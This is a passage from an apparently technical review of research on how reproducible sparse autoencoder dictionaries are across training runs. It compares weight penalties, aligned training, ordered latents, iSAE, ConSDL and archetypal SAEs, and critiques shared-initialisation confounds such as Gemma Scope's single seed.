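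The comparison favours residue precision partly because of how the test works. A rule based only on the identity of the amino acids marked by the latent found the intruder in 36% of trials, and the language model found it in 34%. The model seems to have relied mainly on amino-acid identity, which residue precision measures. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the statistic after seeing the results on the same 141 latents, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

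The study's most biologically specific latents scored lowest on stability. Four fire on amino acids that bind zinc, and one fires on the histidine in the HRD motif, a short sequence in the active site of kinases. All five had stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41, so the cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded them. The HRD latent fired on nine of the 23 copies of the motif among 196,175 amino acids. About half of its firings were on the motif, 114 times the rate expected if it fired on histidines at random.

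Across more latents in the same layer, breadth seems to matter more for stability than meaning does. Among 98 latents that fire mainly on one amino acid, those that cover more of its occurrences are more stable (rank correlation 0.58). For each of the 18 amino acids with several such latents, the one with the widest coverage was stable, but only 29 of the other 78 were. In GPT-2, the narrow latents that fail to recur often track word fragments, which are easy to dismiss, but in Boltz-1 some of them track known functional sites.

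Jedryszek and Crook checked whether other runs represented these sites with a different set of latents in the same subspace. For each of the five latents, they compared across runs the directions of the latents that fire with it. The overlap averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid latents, so they found no sign of a shared subspace with this comparison. They didn't vary how they grouped the latents, and a different grouping might reveal one. They also didn't remove the latents to see whether Boltz-1's predictions depend on them.

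## Training methods that aim at the same dictionary in every run

A latent that detects zinc-binding sites is of limited use to a biologist if the next run doesn't learn it. Between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers published five ways of changing SAE training so that different runs learn more similar dictionaries. In all five papers, the main comparison is between runs that start from different random weights. A shared start can make two dictionaries look alike even if training did nothing to bring them together, and this is a suspected reason why archetypal dictionaries look alike across runs.

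### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, argue that sparse activations alone leave too many dictionaries equally good. They add a penalty on the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \lambda_w \bigl( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 \bigr).$$

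The last term is the sum of all squared weights times a small constant λ_w. A TopK SAE has no sparsity term *S*. If the decoder vectors have length one, their squared lengths always add up to *F*, so the weight penalty acts only on the encoder.

The penalty could help by erasing traces of the random initialization. If the activations have no component along some direction, an encoder vector gets no gradient along it. Without the penalty, the vector would keep its initial value there, which differs between runs, but the penalty shrinks that value to zero. The penalty also kills latents that reduce the reconstruction error by less than their weights add to the penalty, and this seems to be the larger effect.

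The main test uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds. By the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, fewer than 2% of live latents recur without the penalty and about 35% recur with it. But the penalty kills roughly 90% of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 live latents at *k* = 40. The number of shared latents may therefore have less than doubled, since 35% of 1,699 is about 600 and 2% of the full dictionary is about 330.

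The unpenalised runs are also an unusually weak baseline. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run is at most 0.32, compared with about 0.19 by chance for a dictionary of this shape. Lim and colleagues found that agreement between runs on a Pythia-70m model rises steeply with training, so the unpenalised runs may have been too short, or their dictionaries too wide.

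Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same dictionary as the penalised one, but they didn't train one to check. If they are right, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose a smaller width, which could still be useful.

The result also depends on how the weights are initialised. Each encoder vector starts as a copy of its own decoder vector, though different runs still start in different random directions. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from 1.7% to 22.5% when combined with this initialisation and unit-length decoder vectors. With the penalty alone, the fraction reached only 2.9%.

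The penalty also reportedly makes it more likely that adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations changes the generated text in the expected way. At *k* = 40, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. These rates cover only latents for which a language model could write a valid explanation, which was all 300 sampled latents without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance.

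### Fixing the inner product of encoder and decoder

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) defines a latent's alignment score as the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors, $e_i \cdot d_i$. The score measures how strongly the latent responds to its own contribution, and it doesn't change when the latent is rescaled.

In ordinary SAEs, the scores cluster near 0 and near 1. A latent that scores near 0 fires on inputs that contain little of what it adds to the reconstruction. Higher scores correlate with a closer match in a second dictionary (0.65) and, more weakly, with better explanations (0.32).

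Exact reconstruction requires a score of 1 in simple cases. If a single latent reconstructs $h = d_i$ exactly, its value on that input must be 1, so $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Both latents in the two-dimensional example from the first section satisfy this, since (1, −0.75) · (1, 0) = 1 and (0, 1.25) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.

Aligned training forces the score to 1 for every latent. The optimiser adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder vector from it:

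$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i.$$

For $a_i$ = (0.5, −0.75) and $d_i$ = (1, 0), the inner product is 0.5, so the formula adds half of $d_i$ and gives (1, −0.75). The encoder vector can still point partly in other directions, which lets it subtract its neighbours' contributions.

The change needs no extra setting and almost no extra computation. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and found that it improved reconstruction at matched sparsity. In L1 SAEs with about 4,000 latents, the share of dead latents fell from roughly 20% to nearly zero. On a benchmark that tests whether deleting latents can remove a spurious correlation, aligned SAEs did better than standard SAEs on Pythia at all sparsity levels, but on Gemma standard SAEs did slightly better at 110 active latents or fewer.

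On layer 12 of Gemma, with about 65,000 latents, aligned TopK SAEs with *k* = 20 agreed more across seeds than the SAEs they were compared with, from early in training onward. Agreement was measured by the mean nearest-neighbour cosine.

Part of the lead could come from the absence of dead latents, since each dead latent lowers the mean. Counting matches among only the live latents would show whether it does.

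Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain to removing a rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. But the constraint fixes only one number per latent, the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors, and each of Gemma's encoder vectors has 2,304 entries. It also doesn't distinguish between dictionaries that are rotations of each other. For example, if a dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, rotating all encoder and decoder vectors by 60 degrees leaves every inner product at 1. Both dictionaries remain allowed, so if aligned training brings such runs together, it must do so by changing the path of training.

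### Putting the latents in order

Wang and colleagues remove the freedom to reorder latents by training every nested portion of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{F} p_\ell \,\Bigl\lVert h - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i d_i \Bigr\rVert_2^2.$$

The TopK step first chooses the active latents. The inner sum then uses only those among the first ℓ latents, and $p_\ell$ is the weight on prefix length ℓ. Latents early in the list appear in almost every term, so training moves the most useful directions to the front. A Matryoshka SAE does the same with only a few prefix lengths, so it does not fix the order of latents within each group.

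One-to-one matching already ignores the order of latents, so an ordered SAE can raise the matched cosine only if the nested loss also leads runs to better or more similar directions. The direct benefit of ordering is convenience, since a researcher could expect latent 17 in one run to correspond to a latent near position 17 in another.

A theorem in the paper says that the ordered solution is unique and equals the true dictionary. It assumes that sparse combinations of a dictionary generated the data, that the dictionary meets the condition for uniqueness, and that the true directions are sorted by how often they occur. As stated, it fails in a small case:

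- Half of the inputs are one unit vector and half are another, 60 degrees away, and one latent may be active at a time.
- The true dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. Its first latent alone reconstructs only half of them, so the average squared error at length one is 0.5.
- If the first latent instead points halfway between the two directions and handles all inputs, the error is 0.25 at both lengths.
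- With a weight of 0.8 on length one and 0.2 on length two, the total loss is 0.4 for the true dictionary and 0.25 for the wrong one.

The nested loss can thus pull early latents towards blends of several features, and how strongly it does so depends on the weights.

In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies described earlier, ordered SAEs recovered the true directions much better than TopK SAEs. Agreement between runs improved less, from 0.57 for TopK SAEs to 0.66 for ordered SAEs, while Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.53 to 0.54. The ordered SAEs in this test also used a schedule that freezes latents one at a time from the front. In the smaller synthetic test, ordered SAEs agreed across runs about as well as the others and reconstructed worse.

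To test whether latents recur in the same order, Wang and colleagues match the latents of two runs and compute the rank correlation between their positions. The correlation is 1 if every latent keeps its position and near 0 if the positions are unrelated. If there are three latents and the first two swap places, it is 0.5.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, this correlation reached almost 0.8 for ordered SAEs and about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups. The directions of the early latents also matched more closely across seeds in ordered SAEs. This advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random group sizes disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs matched less closely. They also reconstructed slightly worse, so the researchers compared training checkpoints with similar loss.

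The late latents seem to have barely trained. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same starting weights, using the Pile for one and Dolma for the other. For ordered SAEs, the rank correlation was near 1.0 and the average cosine was 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that later latents receive smaller updates and stay near where they began, and a comparison of trained SAEs with their own starting weights supports this. This would also explain why those latents disagree when the starting weights differ.

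Comparing runs across the two text collections also gives a rare measurement of disagreement caused by data. The order and the directions both agreed about 0.1 to 0.2 less between runs that differed in text as well as seed than between runs on the same collection. An ordered SAE takes more compute to train than an ordinary one because training has to cover all the lengths.

### Why one linear pass gives poor sparse codes

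A sparse code is the list of latent values for one input, and a standard SAE's encoder computes it in a single step. The example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows the problem with this.

Call them $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and let the input be $4d_1 + 3d_2$. If each encoder vector equals its decoder vector, the inner products are 2.5, 1 and −3.5. Keeping the two largest gives the reconstruction $2.5d_1 + d_2$, which leaves a quarter of the input's squared length unexplained. The correct latents are active, but their values are too low because $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a negative inner product.

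A different encoder vector could correct the first value. With $d_1$ = (1, 0), the vector (1, 0.577) is perpendicular to $d_2$ and gives exactly 4. But on an input made of $d_1$ and $d_3$, the correct encoder vector for the first latent is (1, −0.577), which is perpendicular to $d_3$. The correct vector depends on which other latents are active, and a linear encoder has only one vector per latent.

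Sparse coding solves for the code separately on each input, with the dictionary held fixed. A standard procedure starts from *z* = 0 and repeats

$$z \leftarrow \bigl[\, z + \eta\, D^\top (h - D z) - \eta\lambda \,\bigr]_+,$$

where *D* holds the decoder vectors, η is a step size, λ is the sparsity penalty, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Since *z* starts at zero, the first step computes $\eta D^\top h - \eta\lambda$ and drops the negatives, exactly as a linear encoder with a ReLU would. Later steps compare each latent with what the others have left unexplained. In the example, with η = 2/3 and almost no penalty, the first step gives 1.67 and 0.67, the second 2.44 and 1.44, and after eleven steps the values are within 0.05 of 4 and 3.

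In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to measure how much accuracy is lost when an SAE computes its latent values in a single encoder pass instead of solving for them. They trained SAEs on 768-dimensional vectors built from 3,072 known directions, with about 60 active at a time. The TopK SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its latent values had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Solving for the values with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.95 and the explained variance from 0.81 to 0.92. For an L1 SAE, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.98.

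Better codes did not make up for a poor dictionary. With 9,216 true directions, the TopK SAE's average cosine with them was 0.23, and solving for the codes left the correlation at 0.05. If poor codes contribute to disagreement between runs, they have to be improved during training, because each update of a decoder vector depends on the values its latent took.

### Signed latents and a deeper encoder

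Nelson and colleagues keep an encoder but change three things about a TopK SAE, each for a different reason.

One method first lets latents take negative values by keeping the *k* latents with the largest absolute values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.

They next add a penalty that discourages latents with similar decoder vectors from firing together. For each input, it takes the 2*k* latents with the largest values before the sparsity step, sums the squared cosines between each latent's decoder vector and the others, and averages the sums. For two latents with decoder vectors 60 degrees apart, the penalty would be 0.25. Their theorem assumes a bound on how much the dictionary distorts lengths, and the penalty pushes the dictionary towards meeting it. The penalised version is called the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

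In the third change, the encoder feeds the code back through a learned matrix five times, imitating the procedure above with a fixed amount of computation.

On synthetic data with independent random directions, all three changes together raised the average matched cosine between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. The results followed a different pattern on real activations, with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40. Each row of the table adds one change to the setup in the row above. Overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

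| SAE | Pythia-160M: cosine | Overlap | Squared error | DINOv2: cosine | Overlap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| Signed latents | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| + similarity penalty (iSAE) | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

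Signed latents account for all of the gain in the dictionary, since adding the similarity penalty slightly lowers the matched cosine on both models. The penalty also lowers overlap on Pythia but raises it on DINOv2. An overlap of 0.398 means that roughly 23 of the 40 active latents coincide across two Pythia runs, and signed latents raise this to about 31. Reconstruction error is 7% to 8% higher with signed latents than with TopK.

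The five-step encoder reconstructs best, but its runs agree with one another the least, falling below the plain TopK SAE on both models. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the encoder is expressive enough but that training fails to find the same solution each time. This result weighs against the view that lower reconstruction error makes runs agree more. Their theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit of zero error.

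In downstream tests on Pythia, the TopK SAE was the best of the four at removing spurious correlations (0.381, against 0.348 for iSAE and 0.293 with the five-step encoder). The four performed almost equally well when probing for known concepts.

### Solving for the code on every input

Choi and colleagues drop the encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), alternates between finding codes and updating the dictionary:

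1. For each input, run 30 steps of an accelerated version of the procedure above.
2. Keep the latents that came out active and recompute their values without the sparsity penalty.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the decoder vectors to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty when two very similar latents fire on the same input.

The second step corrects the shrinkage caused by the penalty. With a single latent, an input of five times its decoder vector and a penalty of λ = 1, the penalised loss is lowest when the latent's value is 4. Updating the dictionary with that value would treat the missing fifth as an error to fix, so the second step recomputes the value without the penalty, which gives 5.

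Both additions matter. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, the first step alone left 9,767 latents dead and gave an average matched cosine of 0.29 between runs. Recomputing the values raised the cosine to 0.84 and removed the dead latents, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The similarity penalty removed all of these and lowered the cosine to 0.81. Duplicates inflate the cosine because several copies of a latent in one run can pair with several copies in another. Deleting duplicates from the version without the penalty lowered its cosine to 0.79.

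Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, at three widths and three sparsity levels, with three seeds each. The seed changed the initial weights and the order of the data. They measured dictionary agreement as the average cosine similarity of one-to-one matches, and code agreement as the average correlation between the values of matched latents. Each agreement figure in the table is averaged over the nine combinations of width and sparsity.

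| Model | Dictionary: TopK | Dictionary: ConSDL | Margin over best SAE | Codes: TopK | Codes: ConSDL | Margin over best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.78 | +4.8% | 0.63 | 0.73 | +16.8% |
| DINOv2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | +1.6% | 0.69 | 0.78 | +14.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.69 | 0.77 | +1.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.77 | 0.88 | +2.3% | 0.74 | 0.82 | +9.6% |
| All four | 0.73 | 0.84 | +1.9% | 0.69 | 0.78 | +13.3% |

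The paper's headline gains of 17.6% for the dictionary and 35.9% for the codes are relative to the average of the six SAE types, which includes Matryoshka SAEs at 0.53 and 0.51. The gains are much smaller against the best SAE for each measure, and they nearly disappear on Pythia, where a standard L1 SAE reaches a code agreement of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for ConSDL.

However, no single SAE type does well on both dictionary agreement and code agreement. The strongest alternative on dictionary agreement is the matching-pursuit SAE, which averages 0.82. It picks latents one at a time according to what the previous ones left unexplained. Its code agreement is only 0.49, and about a quarter of its latents are dead or duplicates. Its runs can also agree on incorrect directions. On synthetic data with 3,072 true directions of unequal frequency, two matching-pursuit runs had an average matched cosine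 of 0.60 with each other but only 0.25 with the true directions. ConSDL scored 0.96 and 0.97 respectively on the same data.

The choice of settings slightly favours ConSDL. For ConSDL and the L1 SAE, the researchers tried several penalties near each target sparsity and kept the one with the highest product of dictionary agreement and share of usable latents. For TopK-style SAEs, the target sparsity determined *k*. On CLIP at the smallest width, several ConSDL settings beat the best SAE on both measures, so its lead there doesn't depend on a single setting.

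ConSDL does about as well as the SAEs at reconstruction and at finding known concepts with one or five latents. However, it takes eight to ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, excluding the language model's own forward pass, and about twenty times as long to compute codes after training. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and don't claim that the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

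ConSDL runs with different seeds agree closely at one width, but the latents they learn change with the width. In CLIP, one latent for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 latents corresponds to six in a dictionary of 12,288, for fur, tails, muzzles, puppies and similar details. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the reproducible latents in the narrow dictionary have at least two reproducible counterparts in the wide one, compared with 12% to 37% for L1 SAEs.

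### Which gains can be compared

The table gives each method's result on its own measure, with the baseline from the same paper.

| Method | Tested on | Measure | Baseline | With the method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Pythia-70M | Share of live latents with encoder and decoder matches | under 2% | about 35% | About 90% of latents die |
| Aligned training | Gemma 2 2B | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | curve only | higher throughout training | Almost none |
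| Ordered latents | Synthetic data | Mean one-to-one cosine | 0.57 | 0.66 | More computation, and worse agreement among late latents |
| iSAE | Pythia-160M | Mean one-to-one cosine | 0.81 | 0.86 | 8% more reconstruction error |
| ConSDL | Four models | Mean one-to-one cosine | 0.73 | 0.84 | 8 to 10 times the training time |

Most of these rows can't be ranked because the measures differ and the baselines range from almost no agreement to 0.81. The weight penalty has the largest relative gain, but it starts from the weakest baseline, and its score counts only the surviving features.

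ConSDL and iSAE are the exception, because Choi and colleagues trained both under the same conditions. Dictionary agreement averaged 0.73 for TopK, 0.77 for iSAE and 0.84 for ConSDL. iSAE's gain of 0.04 over TopK is close to the 0.045 that Nelson and colleagues found on Pythia, so it is the only result in the table that a second group has reproduced.

The improvement in iSAE's codes did not reproduce. Nelson and colleagues found that iSAE's active latents overlapped more than TopK's, but Choi and colleagues measured a code agreement of 0.43 for iSAE and 0.69 for TopK. The two groups used different measures, and how they handled signs may explain part of the conflict. A signed latent can appear in another run with both its direction and its values negated. Nelson and colleagues aligned the signs before comparing codes. If Choi and colleagues didn't, negated matches would have lowered iSAE's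 score.

The synthetic tests also conflict, and each paper's tests favour its own method. Nelson and colleagues used data that included negative strengths, and TopK runs agreed at 0.61. Choi and colleagues used only positive strengths, and in their easiest setting TopK runs agreed at 0.97 and iSAE runs at 0.75. It is unknown which data are closer to a real model's activations, although the gain from signed latents on Pythia suggests that opposite directions do occur in its activations.

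The comparison by Choi and colleagues omits the weight penalty, aligned training and ordered SAEs, and no independent test of these three methods seems to have appeared. The comparison also omits two proposals from 2025. Chen and colleagues set target firing frequencies for groups of latents, and *FaithfulSAE* replaces web text with text that the language model generated itself. Choi and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs but couldn't get results stable enough to report. ConSDL is too recent for anyone to have repeated its experiments.

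## Archetypal dictionaries and the effect of a shared starting point

The archetypal SAE was introduced to reduce disagreement between runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricted where decoder vectors can point, and the resulting dictionaries for image models agreed closely across runs. But all the archetypal runs started from the same decoder vectors, and later work attributes the agreement to that shared start.

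### Decoder vectors built from the data

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere, including far from any activation vector the model produces. Fel and colleagues argue that, because of this freedom, small changes in the data or the starting weights can produce very different dictionaries. They also worry that adding such a vector to the activations may not trigger any real mechanism in the model.

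Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994 that describes data points as mixtures of extreme examples. Every decoder vector must be a weighted average of fixed reference points:

$$D = W C, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

The rows of *D* are the decoder vectors and the rows of *C* are the reference points. Training adjusts the weights *W* and keeps *C* fixed. For example, with reference points (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the decoder vector (2, 2). Every possible decoder vector lies in the triangle formed by these points, so none can point in the direction (1, −1).

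Using every activation vector as a reference point would cost too much. Fel and colleagues instead use 32,000 k-means centroids (cluster centres) as *C*. Centroids are averages, so they miss the outermost activations and the dictionary reconstructs less well. A relaxed version makes up for this with a small correction to each decoder vector:

$$D = W C + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta.$$

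With δ = 1, the vector (2, 2) could move to (2.6, 1.2), for instance, but no further than a distance of 1.

In their code, *W* starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so latent 1 begins exactly at centroid 1, latent 2 at centroid 2, and so on.

### Results on image models

Fel and colleagues compared the relaxed archetypal SAE, built on a TopK SAE, with ordinary SAEs and two older methods based on matrix factorisation. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 latents. Stability is the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors matched one-to-one.

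| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The archetypal SAE matches the factorisation methods on stability and the TopK SAE on reconstruction. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability score near 0.5 as meaning that, to a first approximation, half the concepts recur and the other half are new, but the score is an average cosine, which can't establish that alone.

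They also give a theoretical argument. If the reference points *C* and *C*′ of two dictionaries differ by at most ε, then

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert \le \sqrt{F}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{F}\,\min\bigl(\lVert C \rVert, \lVert C' \rVert\bigr),$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For identical reference points the first term is zero, but the second is not. With 32,000 reference points of length one, the second term is about 358√*F*. Two dictionaries whose vectors have length at most one can never be more than 2√*F* apart, so the bound rules nothing out.

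Archetypal SAEs also do better on two other benchmarks, neither of which compares runs. One measures how closely the best-matching decoder vector lines up with the direction an image classifier uses for each class. For a ConvNeXt model with about 32,000 latents, the relaxed archetypal SAE with δ = 1 scored 0.558 and TopK scored 0.168. With 512 latents, the archetypal SAE scored lower than TopK, at 0.117 against 0.168.

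The other benchmark uses collages of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20, and tests whether each object has a single latent that detects it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. The TopK score is weak, because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with a set of 20 objects.

### Stability and stabilisation

Brzozowski and Chung object that the comparison between runs was uneven. *W* starts as the identity and every archetypal run uses the same centroids, so any two of these runs have identical decoder vectors before training begins. Their encoder weights and data order still differ, but the stability score compares only decoder vectors. The ordinary SAEs did not start with identical decoder vectors.

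The literature tends to merge stability and stabilisation, which are separate properties. **Stability** is agreement between two dictionaries at the end of training. **Stabilisation** is convergence during training, in which dictionaries that start out different become more alike. A shared starting point can produce stability without any stabilisation.

In the earlier example of a plane, two dictionaries rotated by 60 degrees describe the data equally well. If two runs start near the first dictionary, both will probably end there and get a stability score close to 1, even though the second fits the data just as well.

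A shared start can still help with reproducing a result, because a laboratory that publishes its centroids makes it easier for others to train a similar dictionary. But researchers also treat a latent's recurrence across runs as evidence that it reflects something in the model, and agreement that existed before training can't support that inference.

### Archetypal SAEs from different starts

To test for stabilisation, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents and *k* = 20 on layer 6 of Pythia-160m. Throughout training, they measured the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair as one minus the average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity.

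| Condition | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | high | about 0.17 |
| Archetypal TopK, random starts | about 0.88 | about 0.35 |
| Archetypal TopK, shared centroids | 0 | 0 |

A distance of 0.88 is about what two unrelated dictionaries of this size would have by chance. Archetypal runs that started apart converged, but they ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK runs. In this setting, the archetypal constraint slowed stabilisation.

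The random starts may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. Brzozowski and Chung drew *W* and the corrections at random and kept the same centroids for both runs. If each row of *W* spreads its weight over thousands of centroids, their average lies close to the centre of the data, and the random correction largely determines the direction. A starting distance at chance level is consistent with this. Each latent would then have to move back towards a useful centroid, which the published method never requires.

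A fairer test would keep the identity start but run k-means separately for each SAE, with a different seed or data sample, as would happen if two laboratories applied the method independently. Neither paper reports this experiment. Fel and colleagues mention a similar trend in their stability results when they changed 5% or 10% of the data, but they don't say whether they recomputed the centroids.

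### Removing the constraint

Brzozowski and Chung also kept the shared starting point and removed the archetypal constraint. They used a public notebook from Fel and colleagues, which trains on DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m. Distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

| Condition | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: explained variance |
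|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Archetypal TopK, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |

Sharing the centroids cut the distance between ordinary TopK runs by 84% on DINOv2 and 44% on Pythia. Adding the archetypal constraint to runs with shared centroids increased the distance. Both pairs with shared centroids start at a distance of zero, so their final distances measure how far they moved apart during training. The archetypal runs also reconstructed worse, especially on Pythia.

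An archetypal SAE without its constraint is the same model as the ordinary SAE that started from the centroids, so their identical results are not independent confirmation.

On the same layer of Pythia, archetypal runs with shared centroids ended 0.170 apart in this experiment but stayed at zero in the previous one. The experiments used different text, training lengths and matching rules, which could explain some of the difference. The distance would also be exactly zero if the two runs shared their encoder weights and data order, since they would then be the same computation done twice.

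It is also uncertain how stable the archetypal SAE is on DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung's distance of 0.243 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.757, well below the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues report. Brzozowski and Chung used a single image class and centred the activations, which avoids the inflated cosines described earlier. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying code library. The published ImageNet results may still have used standardised data.

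### How much the criticism establishes

The code that Fel and colleagues printed contains the identity matrix, so it is hard to dispute that their archetypal runs share a starting point. Their stability scores therefore can't show that archetypal runs converge. There is much less evidence that the constraint slows convergence. It comes from one layer of one language model, with one value of δ and no search over settings. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that other settings or longer training might change the ranking.

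Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method, aligned training, which they proposed a month earlier in a paper that cites their criticism of archetypal SAEs. Their code is public, so others can check the comparisons.

The criticism doesn't cover the classifier and collage benchmarks, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. But the centroids might account for those results too. The natural control would be an ordinary SAE that starts from the same centroids, but neither paper reports its score on either benchmark.

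Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and there seems to be no independent test of archetypal SAEs across seeds. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160m in *HiPACE*, but they were studying absorption and didn't compare runs. They checked whether the same latent fired most strongly for every word in a family, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". With archetypal SAEs it always did, which suggests that these SAEs were poor at telling related words apart.

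### What each study changes between runs

Brzozowski and Chung list what varies between runs in three studies. They found from Song and colleagues' code that every run sees the same training batches, because the random numbers that select them are fixed. The table adds three more studies to their list.

| Study | Starting decoder vectors | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same, in the same order |
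| Song and colleagues | Different | Same, in the same order |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Same | Different order |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different | Same, in the same order |
| Choi and colleagues | Different | Different order |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | Different | Different samples |

The archetypal experiment is the only one in the table that keeps the starting decoder vectors fixed. Its score measures the effect of the data order and the encoder's starting weights, while Paulo and Belrose's scores measure the effect of the starting weights as a whole. The archetypal score of 0.927 and their 42% would therefore not be comparable even if both used the same metric.

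### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

A shared starting point can also affect studies that don't compare seeds. DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection covers many layers of the Gemma 2 models, and researchers use it to trace how features develop from layer to layer. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection was initialised with the same random seed.

Two SAEs with the same shape and seed would normally begin with the same decoder vectors. If one is trained on layer 12 and the other on layer 13, latent 500 would start in the same direction in both. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream have similar activations, so training is likely to push the two latents along similar paths.

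Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents between adjacent layers and reported positive results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the dictionaries sharing a seed. A match might mean that the model carries a direction from one layer to the next. It might also mean that both latents barely moved from their shared starting point, or that several dictionaries fit both layers equally well and the shared starting point led training to the same one twice. How much each possibility contributed is unknown.

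Comparing the positions of matched latents is an easy way to check for a shared starting point, as it was for the data budgets of Ghosh and colleagues. If the starting points were unrelated, only about one matched pair in the whole dictionary should share a position, so hundreds of such pairs would suggest a shared one.

A stronger check is to retrain the SAE at one layer with a new seed and repeat the matching. Agreement between two seeds at one layer is a rough ceiling on the agreement to expect between layers, since dictionaries for different layers have no obvious reason to agree more than two dictionaries for the same layer. If 42% of latents recur across seeds at one layer but 80% match between neighbouring layers, a shared starting point is a likely explanation for the excess.

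## Pooling and jointly training several dictionaries

A laboratory that has trained several SAEs on the same activations can combine them instead of choosing one. It can collect the latents that recur across them into a new dictionary, or add up their outputs. It can also train several SAEs at once with a reward for agreement.

### Collecting the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues built new GPT-2 dictionaries out of old ones in four steps:

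1. Train several TopK SAEs from different starting weights, each with 16,384 latents and a billion tokens.
2. Go through all their latents, one run after another. Add a latent to the pool only if its decoder vector has a cosine below 0.7 with every latent already there.
3. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the same runs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 pooled latents most likely to reappear, and train it for about 2 million tokens.

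The last step uses only 0.2% as many tokens as one source run. It is needed at least for the encoder, because a latent's encoder vector must subtract its neighbours' contributions, and the pooled latents have new neighbours.

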